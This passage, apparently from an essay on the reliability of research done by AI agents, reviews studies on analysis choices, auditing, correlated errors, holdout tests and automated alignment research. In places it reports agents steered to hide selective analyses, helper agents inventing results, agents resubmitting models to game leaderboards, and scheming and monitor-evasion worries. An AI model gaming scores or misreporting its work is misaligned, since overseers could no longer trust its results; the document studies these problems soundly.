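In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of study with AI agents, using the referee data, a METR trial of AI tools for programmers, and American election surveys. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents decided everything else, including how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for, and what kind of statistical model to fit. The researchers did 4,946 runs across four language models and five sets of instructions.

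An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. It rejected runs for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Results still varied widely among the runs that passed. On the election data, the runs tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Among the runs that passed, some found a closer fit and others a looser one.

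The agent's conclusions depended heavily on its instructions. In some runs, Bertran and colleagues told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false. In others, they told it to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and a stronger version of that instruction included the sentence "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most supportive instructions by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. The prompt is therefore part of the groundwork, and Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish it with their code and data.

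A laboratory is unlikely to give an agent such blatant instructions. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Bertran and colleagues compare this to the human studies, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little relation to their findings. Telling an agent to make the best case for a new recipe might have a larger effect than a remark about plausibility, but a smaller one than the blatant instructions.

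### Why auditing each run didn't remove the spread

The audit caught a lot of the steering. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most supportive instructions, compared with 21% of those with the sceptical ones, and the instructions made less difference among the runs that passed. They still made some difference, because the auditor judged each run on its own, and a run can be sound even if most other sound runs would contradict it.

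Suppose an agent could analyse mixtures A and B in 20 defensible ways, of which six favour B and 14 favour A. An auditor examining each analysis on its own would pass all 20, so the auditor will also pass a report that contains only one of the six. To see the problem, the auditor would have to know about the 14 that favour A, which the agent may never have run. The reviewer of the invented memo could check every step behind result 7 and find no mistake, although most other reasonable analyses would have favoured A.

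The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models doing the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 48% for the model it rejected most often. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but it may also have been more willing to accept choices it would have made itself. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate such auditors is an open question, and that AI models may share blind spots.

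### How much of the code reaches the report

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared what analysts did in their code with what they wrote in their reports. They used 204 of the AI analyses of the referee data, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and analyses by 19 human teams from the original study who had shared their scripts.

Their tool, also called ForkSCOPE, uses a language model to assign every line of each script either to a decision or to a routine task, such as loading a file or drawing a chart. It then divides the written report into separate claims and links each decision to any claims about it. For example, if a script drops all players with no skin-tone rating, the tool looks for a sentence in the report about dropping them. A *silent decision* is one that is in the code but not stated in the report.

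The AI agents' reports alone were enough to recover about 64% of the decisions in their code, compared with about 53% for the human teams' reports. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for the agents and 85% for the humans. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent.

The share of decisions that are silent, meaning the report never refers to them, is much smaller than the share that a reader couldn't recover. One likely reason is that reports describe many decisions only vaguely. For example, "we adjusted for player characteristics" refers to a decision, but a reader couldn't work out from it which characteristics the analyst used.

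The agents look better than the humans here, but only 19 human scripts were available, and Balaji and colleagues warn that their tool recovered the human decisions less reliably. The agents also had explicit instructions to document all their methodological choices, so leaving out about a third of them is not a great result.

The silent share is uncertain as well. It roughly doubled when the researchers used a different model to read the scripts, and they don't know which model was more accurate. It also covers only the script the analyst delivered. If an agent tried three other analyses and deleted them before writing the final script, the tool could not count them.

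If the same rates held for the invented memo, a careful reader could recover about 38 of the 60 choices behind its 12 results, and four or five would not be mentioned at all. Real memos about training runs could disclose more or less than reports on football data. Most of the 340 other choices, which include the one-hour optimiser trials, would not be counted.

### Which choices change the answer

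Whether a report states a decision does not show how much that decision affects the conclusion, so Balaji and colleagues also looked at where the analyses diverged. Their tool grouped decisions that did the same thing under different names. It then treated two decisions as rival options for a single choice if a competent analyst could not make both in the same script. This produced 317 choices with 777 options in total.

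Only 17 of the 317 were *pivotal choices*, which come up in many analyses and are made differently from one analysis to another. To count as pivotal, a choice had to come up in at least a quarter of the analyses and have an "effective number" of options above 1.5. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of analyses that use each option, the effective number is 1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). An even split between two options gives 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

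This measure is generous because never facing a choice counts as one of the options. A choice would still score 2 if half the analyses never faced it and the other half all resolved it the same way. Of the 18 choices that came up often enough, 17 passed. The total of 317 is also approximate. When the researchers repeated the grouping on identical input, they got between about 281 and 317 choices, though the most common ones stayed the same.

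Balaji and colleagues then tested whether these choices predicted the results. A statistical model using only the 17 pivotal choices was tested on analyses it had not been trained on. It explained about 26% of the variation in whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 3% of the variation in the estimated size of the effect. In a larger set of 36 choices, the one that contributed most to the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. That choice can decide whether a result counts as significant while leaving the estimate almost unchanged.

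These figures are only correlations, because nobody reran the analyses with a single choice changed. Agents that calculate standard errors one way may also differ in other choices. A rare choice can also matter a lot. Only 22 of the 223 analyses dropped one sensitive variable, too few for that choice to count as pivotal, so a reviewer who checked only the 17 would miss it. Human analyses are no easier to explain. When Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams study the same question about immigration, the choices the researchers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results.

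Bertran and colleagues came closer to testing directly whether undocumented choices matter. They gave AI agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study. The agents settled whatever the team hadn't specified and could depart from the method where they thought it necessary. Their estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the gaps in this team's documentation seem to have been harmless. But the test covered only one team, and if all the agents filled a gap in the same way, it couldn't show whether a different choice would have changed the estimate.

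A reviewer could do the same with the invented memo by giving several other agents only its text and checking whether they still prefer mixture B. If they disagreed, she would know that the memo had left out something important.

### Honest reports of weak research

More recent agents have produced reports with serious faults that were easy to see. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

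The first paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits and that the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait partly by counting words typical of it, which he considered potentially circular. He also saw little justification for the small training datasets. He thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact.

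The other agent had to design an alarm for when a model's predictions become less accurate on new data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen called that conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, though he agreed from his own experience that the signals it tried don't work. He also thought the agent's alternative method was largely a copy of earlier work.

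But Nguyen praised the paper's honesty and said it documented its limitations thoroughly, sometimes to excess. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. The agents started with more exciting claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them, although 7 of 11 colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the agents would p-hack or report results selectively. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. A second attempt at the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly honest and had many of the same weaknesses.

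These agents disclosed more than the 2025 systems did, but the tasks and instructions were also different, so the improvement may not come entirely from better models. The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose as a possible bias.

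The logs showed that the agents had narrowed their options early. In the personality project, the agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tested the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Both decisions resemble the one-hour optimiser trials in the invented example. The human authors found many of the agents' initial ideas similar to their own early ones, so the agents had started in a reasonable place.

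Extensive disclosure also made the papers hard to use. Africa found so many hedges in the writing that they often obscured what the agent had done, and Nguyen couldn't quickly separate the important points from the noise. This is a practical problem for Betz's proposal that researchers hedge their claims. The agents had obtained AI reviews of their drafts that identified many of the faults the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of the faults similar weight. They mostly responded by adding more caveats and continuing with the same approach.

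## How much error does the groundwork pass on to the decision?

A reviewer with a long list of admitted faults needs to know which of them could change the decision, and that depends partly on how the decision uses the faulty result. A mistake in one of 12 results can ruin a recommendation that needs all 12, but it may hardly matter if the other 11 support the same conclusion on their own. Simple probability can illustrate the difference. The reliabilities below are invented, like the project itself, so they show how errors combine but don't estimate how often agents make them.

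### When every result has to hold

Suppose the large training run is worth $50 million only if all 12 results in the memo are right. Result 7, for example, is that mixture B beats mixture A, and another is that the chosen learning rate suits larger models. If each result independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.97¹², or about 69%.

A reviewer who read the memo's 12 results one at a time would find each convincing, yet there is almost a one in three chance that at least one is wrong. In the earlier example of Jeffrey's method, a mistaken large run did ten times as much harm as a successful one did good. With those stakes, the laboratory should go ahead only if it is more than 91% confident, which would require each result to be about 99.2% reliable.

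The 69% figure assumes that errors are independent. If they have a common cause, they tend to occur together, which leaves more projects with no errors. In the extreme case where all 12 results fail on the same occasions, the chance that they all hold rises to 97%. It can't fall below 64%, because with a 3% risk for each of the 12 results, the chance that at least one fails is at most 36%. Shared errors are therefore less harmful than separate ones when a decision needs every result.

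Checking a single result doesn't help much when all the results are equally reliable. If the reviewer confirms result 7, the chance that all of them are right rises from 69% to 72%. But if result 7 was only 80% reliable to begin with, that chance was 57%, and the same check raises it by 14 points. She should start with the least reliable result, if she can tell from the memo which one that is.

A result can hold even when one of the 60 earlier choices beneath it was poor. For example, mixture B will often stay ahead of mixture A even if the batch size is slightly off. If the recipe needed all 60 choices to be right, and each were 99% likely to be, the chance of success would fall to 55%, but that figure is too pessimistic for most research.

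### When results back each other up

Now suppose that three of the results are tests of mixture B, on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and that any one of them would be enough to justify using it. Each is wrong 10% of the time. The case for using mixture B fails only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if the errors are independent.

But all three used the automated grader. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the grader has a flaw serious enough to make all three wrong, such as a strong bias toward the longer answers that mixture B produces. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is roughly 50 times the original 0.1%, and almost all of it comes from the grader.

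Running more tests would hardly reduce this risk. A fourth test of the same quality would bring it down from 5.1% to 5.0%, and a hundred more couldn't bring it below 5% if they all used the same grader. If the laboratory instead checked the grader carefully enough to cut the chance of a serious flaw to 1%, the risk would fall to 1.1%.

Separate graders wouldn't make the tests fully independent if the same AI model designed and interpreted all of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often research agents share errors in their groundwork, but researchers have measured shared errors in forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents answered 50 questions and researchers recorded which ones each agent got wrong. The errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means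 no relation and 1 means that the agents always fail together.

Under the standard formula, *N* forecasters with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and a thousand to about 1.5. A market in which ten such agents traded was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, so the other nine produced no detectable improvement.

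Using models from different companies may not fully avoid this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. The paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen makes all the models wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

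Multiple-choice questions give somewhat cleaner evidence, because two models that are both wrong can still pick different answers. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Counting providers can therefore overstate how many independent opinions a laboratory has. But people also fall for the same tempting answers, and a research agent, unlike a model answering a quiz, can run an experiment that proves its first guess wrong.

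*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for managing investments, recommends drawing the agents from several models and combining them with conventional programs that don't use a language model. It warns that shared errors could turn 21 seemingly different investment methods into "a single hidden bet". In the invented project, the equivalent would be to score some of the mathematics questions with a program that only compares the final number with the right answer. Such a program might have bugs, but it wouldn't share the grader's bias toward long answers.

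### The best of 400

The agent also chose which results to put in the memo, and that selection can mislead even if every comparison was fair. Suppose each of its 400 choices was between a small change and the existing recipe, and none of the changes had any real effect. The measured differences would still vary by chance. If the standard error is one percentage point, most changes will appear to help or hurt by no more than a point or two, but the best of the 400 will, on average, look about three points better than the existing recipe.

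A change picked in advance and tested once would have about a 1 in 740 chance of looking that good by luck, so a reviewer who sees only the winning comparison would reasonably find it impressive.

Usually some of the changes do have real effects. Suppose these effects vary as much as the chance errors, typically by one point. The winner will then look about 4.2 points better than the average change, and on average about half of that will be real. The agent was right to prefer it, but a laboratory deciding whether the improvement is worth $50 million would be using an estimate roughly twice the true benefit.

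*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception or flattery. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if none of the 150 had any real effect, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard errors better than no effect. The agents' best methods clearly did have real effects, since they also worked on tests the agents hadn't used, so luck explains only part of their lead.

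The monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had submitted the same model again, hoping luck would raise its score. One of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard. An agent can also produce the same bias unintentionally by trying many things and carrying the best one forward, as it is usually instructed to do.

### How far an early mistake carries

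The 69% figure is the chance that all 12 results hold. The chance that the recipe is better may be higher, because mixture B could be better even if result 7 came from a botched comparison. Some well-known philosophers overlooked this possibility when they argued about whether probable knowledge has to rest on something certain.

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) recounts how the philosopher C. I. Lewis claimed in 1929 that if one probable statement rests on another, which rests on another, and so on without end, the probability of the first must shrink to zero. He reached this conclusion by multiplying the probabilities. Bertrand Russell later made the same mistake. Hans Reichenbach pointed out that both had left out the chance that a statement is true even though its support is false. Russell conceded the error in a letter in 1949, but Lewis still doubted that the correction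 would rescue Reichenbach's position.

Let *a* be the probability that a claim is true if its support is true, and *b* the probability that it is true if its support is false. Then

P(claim) = *a* × P(support) + *b* × (1 − P(support)) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(support).

Suppose mixture B has a 90% chance of being better on the large model if result 7 is right, and a 20% chance if result 7 is wrong. If result 7 is 80% likely to be right, the chance that B is better is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is 76%. Lewis's multiplication would give 72%.

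The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the claim depends on its support. Here it is 0.7, so if the reviewer became ten points less confident in result 7, she should become seven points less confident in mixture B. Result 7 has support of its own, and that support has support in turn. If *a* and *b* are the same at each step, applying the rule *n* times gives

P(claim) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + … + *b*(*a* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ + (*a* − *b*)ⁿ × P(ground),

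where the ground is the finding at the far end of the chain. Only the last term contains the probability of the ground. Unless *a* − *b* is exactly 1, that term gets smaller with every step, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this *fading foundations*.

The table gives the share of a change in the ground's probability that reaches the claim.

| *a* − *b* | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
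|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 90% | 82% | 36% |

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a reviewer would give the claim a 65% chance of being true if she learned that a finding ten steps back was certainly false, and 68% if she learned that it was certainly true, so investigating the finding would waste her time. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, the chances would be 9% and 91%, so investigating would be well worth her time.

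Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate the middle row with a bacterium that inherits a trait from her mother with high probability. They set *a* at 0.99 and *b* at 0.04. Whether the first ancestor had a 70% or a 95% chance of having the trait, the descendant's chance approaches 80% as the line gets longer. But with ten generations in between, the descendant's chance is still 74% in the first case and 89% in the second. The ground can therefore matter a good deal in a chain of realistic length, even though its effect would eventually fade.

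Research projects contain steps of both sorts. Software often links one finding tightly to the next. If the data-loading code reads the wrong file, every score computed from that file is wrong, and further calculations on those scores won't correct the mistake. A step is looser when it brings in new evidence. If the agent picked mixture B on a hunch about textbooks and then tested it properly, the test supports B whether or not the hunch was right, which makes *b* higher and *a* − *b* smaller.

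Atkinson and Peijnenburg also work out what happens when the steps vary. The ground's influence usually still fades, but some of it survives if the steps tighten quickly enough going back along the chain. In one of their examples, half of it remains however long the chain gets. In these exceptional cases each statement is very nearly equivalent to the one before it, which fairly describes a long series of calculations on a single dataset.

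How much error would reach the decision is a better guide to when to stop checking than how obvious a finding looks. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that people can stop giving reasons when they reach something so obvious that going further is pointless. Atkinson and Peijnenburg would have them decide beforehand how much error they can accept in the answer, and stop when reasons further back can't change it by more than that. A reviewer may be sure that the data loader works, but she should check it anyway because so much of any error in it would reach the decision. She can leave a dubious hunch from the first week unchecked if later tests have made it irrelevant.

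This result takes *a* and *b* as given, but for an AI project somebody has to estimate them. When the ground's influence fades, those estimates determine nearly all of the claim's probability. An agent that overrates how well small models predict large ones will be overconfident at every step, and a longer chain won't correct this.

Fading also doesn't make a claim probable. In the loose chain, even if the reviewer verified the distant finding beyond doubt, they would be only 68% confident in the claim.

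A shared instrument may be close to later results even if it was built early. The agent built the grader in week one, but the grader scored the week-six comparisons too, so it is one step away from every result that used it. The formula also applies only to evidence, so it doesn't cover the one-hour optimiser trials.

### How correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion

So far the reviewer has known which results shared a grader and which claim supported which. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI-led research could make these connections very hard to see. They consider a laboratory that uses its current AI agents to research whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy. The research leads to an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next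 agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce a badly wrong assessment. They set aside the possibility that an agent could deliberately corrupt the assessment to mislead its developers.

Errors can arise in individual pieces of research. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model would behave well when it had the chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "fuzzy" because they have no clear criteria for success, and think that people get some of them systematically wrong. Agents trained on human approval would then make the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers miss. They might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py",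 which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the research can also introduce errors, even if every paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models behave, in which case they could all be misleading for the same reason.

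Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that before reading the papers, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming always passes the tests. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If the theory is wrong, a scheming agent passes every test. Each paper honestly reports a 10% chance that the theory is wrong.

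The agent passes all ten tests. The reviewer could allow for the 10% separately for each paper. A scheming agent would then have a 55% chance of passing any one test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) and a 0.25% chance of passing all ten, and the reviewer would conclude that the probability of scheming is about 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten. The chance that a scheming agent passes every test is therefore 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 10%, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. The reviewer's answer would be too low by a factor of more than 30, even though nothing in the papers was wrong and she took their caveats into account.

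Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of such connections. The agents may share weights, training data and training methods. The human reviewers may share biases. And the research may rely throughout on the same methods and concepts. Human research also has the last two problems, but human scientists' brains aren't copies of one another, and they produce fewer papers to combine.

Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same dataset. Others may appear only in a larger group of papers. A laboratory could have an agent pick out a few key papers, so that there is less to combine, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. The reviewer of the invented memo has this problem on a small scale, because the agent picked the 12 results.

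Scientists have often been wrong together. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected this mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think that such correction works poorly for AI safety, because a laboratory might learn that its assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, makes a similar point about tasks that lack safe feedback from outcomes. The $50 million run is a milder case, because the finished model's scores will at least reveal a bad recipe.

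Bowkis and colleagues describe what could happen, but they don't measure how often agents' research papers share errors or how far off a safety assessment would be as a result. They cite developers' tests in which models cheated or lied about impossible coding tasks. They also suggest testing whether agents can combine correlated evidence correctly, and point to methods from forecasting and safety engineering that might help. The forecasting studies support the premise that copies of a model tend to fail together. How much this matters in research depends on how often experiments would expose shared mistakes.

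Chen and colleagues argue that their own kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because they judge methods by benchmarks fixed in advance, which leaves less room for flawed human judgement. For all ten kinds of unwanted behaviour that their agents worked on, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the agents' errors weren't ruining the results. It also mattered that the agents had several benchmarks, because improving the score on just one didn't lead to improvements elsewhere.

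The same study provides some evidence for the worry about shared choices, though. Of the methods that the agents proposed to reduce flattery, 98% used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power-seeking shared a different one. The agents read a common survey of the literature and could see each other's results, so some of this agreement came from Chen and colleagues' setup. The approaches were also effective. But a laboratory would be badly mistaken to count these methods as hundreds of independent discoveries.

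Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. The benchmarks can show that a training method reduces flattery on a given set of questions. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the next step, where someone has to judge whether good scores on ten problems like flattery make a model safe enough to release.

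## When can a fresh test replace an account of the groundwork?

A laboratory could skip most of these calculations and run a fresh test on medium-sized models trained with the old and new recipes. If the new recipe did clearly better, the reviewer would have direct evidence for the claim she cares about, even if the agent had dropped the textbooks for a silly reason.

This is the best defence of leaving exploration unexplained. It especially suits a research agent trained on outcomes, because a test of the recipe works whether or not the agent can explain what it did.

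### Finding an idea and defending it

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether the way someone finds an idea counts for or against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton thought that a good method of inquiry both produced new knowledge and showed that it was sound. In the nineteenth century, more people came to think that scientists should judge a hypothesis, however they arrived at it, by comparing its consequences with what they observe. William Whewell held that every discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace.

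Hans Reichenbach, who corrected Lewis's mistake about chains of probable statements, gave this idea its standard vocabulary. The *context of discovery* is the process by which someone actually comes to an idea, and the *context of justification* is the defence of the idea. Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* traces the terms to Reichenbach's 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. Reichenbach wrote that "the act of discovery escapes logical analysis" and left its study to psychologists and historians. But he also wanted philosophers to reconstruct scientists' thinking in a form that logic could assess. The agent's memo is roughly this kind of reconstruction, because it gives a logical route to the recipe that may not be the route the agent took.

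The main objection is that discovery and justification can't be separated, as Arabatzis argues in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*. This is a serious problem with research agents because the same run can be part of both. The run behind result 7 gave the agent its next idea, and the memo also cites it as evidence. A reviewer who ignored everything about the discovery would therefore have to ignore where her evidence came from.

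*Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?* (2017) discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the useful core of the distinction is the difference between describing what happened and evaluating it. A reviewer can ask why the agent stopped a run after an hour and, separately, whether an hour was long enough. On this more modest reading, she can ignore the agent's motives but still needs the facts about the run. A fresh test lets her ignore many of those facts too, because it supplies evidence that played no part in the discovery.

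### Why unseen data protects against unrecorded choices

A *holdout* is data that researchers set aside to check their conclusions. Suppose the laboratory locks away 1,000 questions before the project begins and uses them once, to test the finished recipe. None of the agent's 400 choices can have depended on those questions, so the recipe can't be tailored to their quirks. If the model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, no matter how many choices the agent made or whether it recorded them.

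Other ways to correct for many comparisons require a full record of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that the correction is easy if you know all the comparisons and nobody chose any of them in response to the holdout's results. An agent that leaves half its comparisons out of its report makes this correction impossible, but the omission doesn't affect a locked holdout. When the best of 400 changes looked 4.2 points better and half of that was luck, a holdout test would on average have shown the true gain of about 2.1 points. The laboratory would need more than 1,000 questions to see that gain clearly, because with 1,000 the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.2 points if their mistakes are unrelated. Reducing the error to half a point takes 20,000 questions.

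The protection disappears if the agent keeps using the holdout and seeing its scores. Suppose the official answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions were chosen by coin toss, so that no method can really do better than 50%. An agent submits 400 sheets of random guesses and learns the total score for each, but never sees an official answer. It reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of the 400 sheets on each question. The combined answers will score about 69% on these questions, but only 50% on new ones.

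Reusing a holdout can make it less reliable even when nobody is trying to cheat. Dwork and colleagues point out that researchers routinely use holdouts to tune settings, select variables and decide when to stop training. In the invented project, the reviewer might reject a recipe because it failed the locked test, and the agent might return a week later with another. If she reuses the same questions, the second result is slightly less trustworthy, and by the tenth attempt the test may give her little protection.

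### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues devised a way to use one holdout many times by limiting how much each answer gives away. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout, while the agent can do whatever it likes with the training data. It works as follows:

1. The agent submits a query, such as the share of questions a particular model answers correctly.
2. The algorithm calculates that share on both the training data and the holdout.
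3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training figure. The agent learns only that the figures roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much an answer can reveal about any single record. If the holdout is an independent random sample from the population the claim is about, its average for each query will, with high probability, be within a chosen margin of the true average. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, *n*, as long as the number of times the agent overfits grows no faster than *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats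 the limit on overfitting as a drawback and proposes another mechanism, which can test a much wider class of hypotheses.

This guarantee requires a lot of data. A single test with 740 questions is accurate to within five points with 95% confidence. The formulas in the 2015 paper require at least 16 million questions for 400 queries and a budget of 20. The laboratory could instead write 400 separate sets of 740 questions, only about 300,000 in all. The formulas allow for the worst case, so a smaller holdout might work well in practice. At a fixed budget, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the method is more useful for an agent that makes millions of queries. A laboratory that approves a few large runs a year would do better to lock away several sets of questions and use each one once.

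### When only the statement needs checking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a physics textbook, for example, you could check its claims yourself or find out who reviewed it and how reputable the professors who wrote it are. He thinks most real evaluation mixes the two. Factoring is his example of nearly pure output evaluation. If an agent tells you that 8,633 is 89 times 97, you can check the answer by multiplying, without knowing anything about the agent.

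Machine-checked proof does the same for whole theorems. The agent writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the program is sound and accepts the proof, the proof is valid whether the agent found it by insight or after many failed attempts.

But the program checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a laboratory wants to prove that its monitor flags every attempt by an agent to read a restricted file. If the formal definition of "read" covers opening the file but not copying it and opening the copy, the proof can be correct even if the monitor is nearly useless. Carlsmith notes that formal methods can't establish whether a formal statement captures the intended idea. Somebody still has to read the theorem and its definitions, although these may be much shorter than the proof. Formal proof can't check the recipe in the invented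 memo at all, because nobody can prove how a large model will score after training.

### Ten failures and tests the agents never saw

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen et al.), shows how much unseen tests can establish in practice. Its agents' methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers. The study covered ten failures: flattery, deception, hallucination, social bias, power-seeking, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

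For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks. As in Anthropic's April experiment, the program scored each method by the share of a gap it closed. Here, that was the gap on each benchmark between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 30%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would get zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

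The winning methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The agents had been working to raise these scores, so the figures include some luck. The agents' top methods also beat the untrained models on hidden benchmarks, which is better evidence. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of failure in a different setting. The one for power-seeking used text-adventure games that the agents hadn't worked with, and the one for hidden instructions used tasks in which the model operates tools. The operating system blocked the agents from this data, so the researchers didn't have to trust them to leave it alone.

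Chen and colleagues then chose one method per failure for further testing, taking whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. They no longer counted that benchmark as an untouched test of the chosen methods because they had used it to choose them. Their final test was Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, because they had not used it to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

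In later experiments, agents optimised Petri scores directly. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is impressive, but Petri no longer counts as a fresh test because the agent spent 60 hours trying to improve Petri scores.

The main study also examined the groundwork. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper about its method, and the system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't invent a better rationale after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another rejected methods whose papers left out important details. The study is good evidence for combining fresh tests with a record, but weaker evidence that the tests would have been enough on their own.

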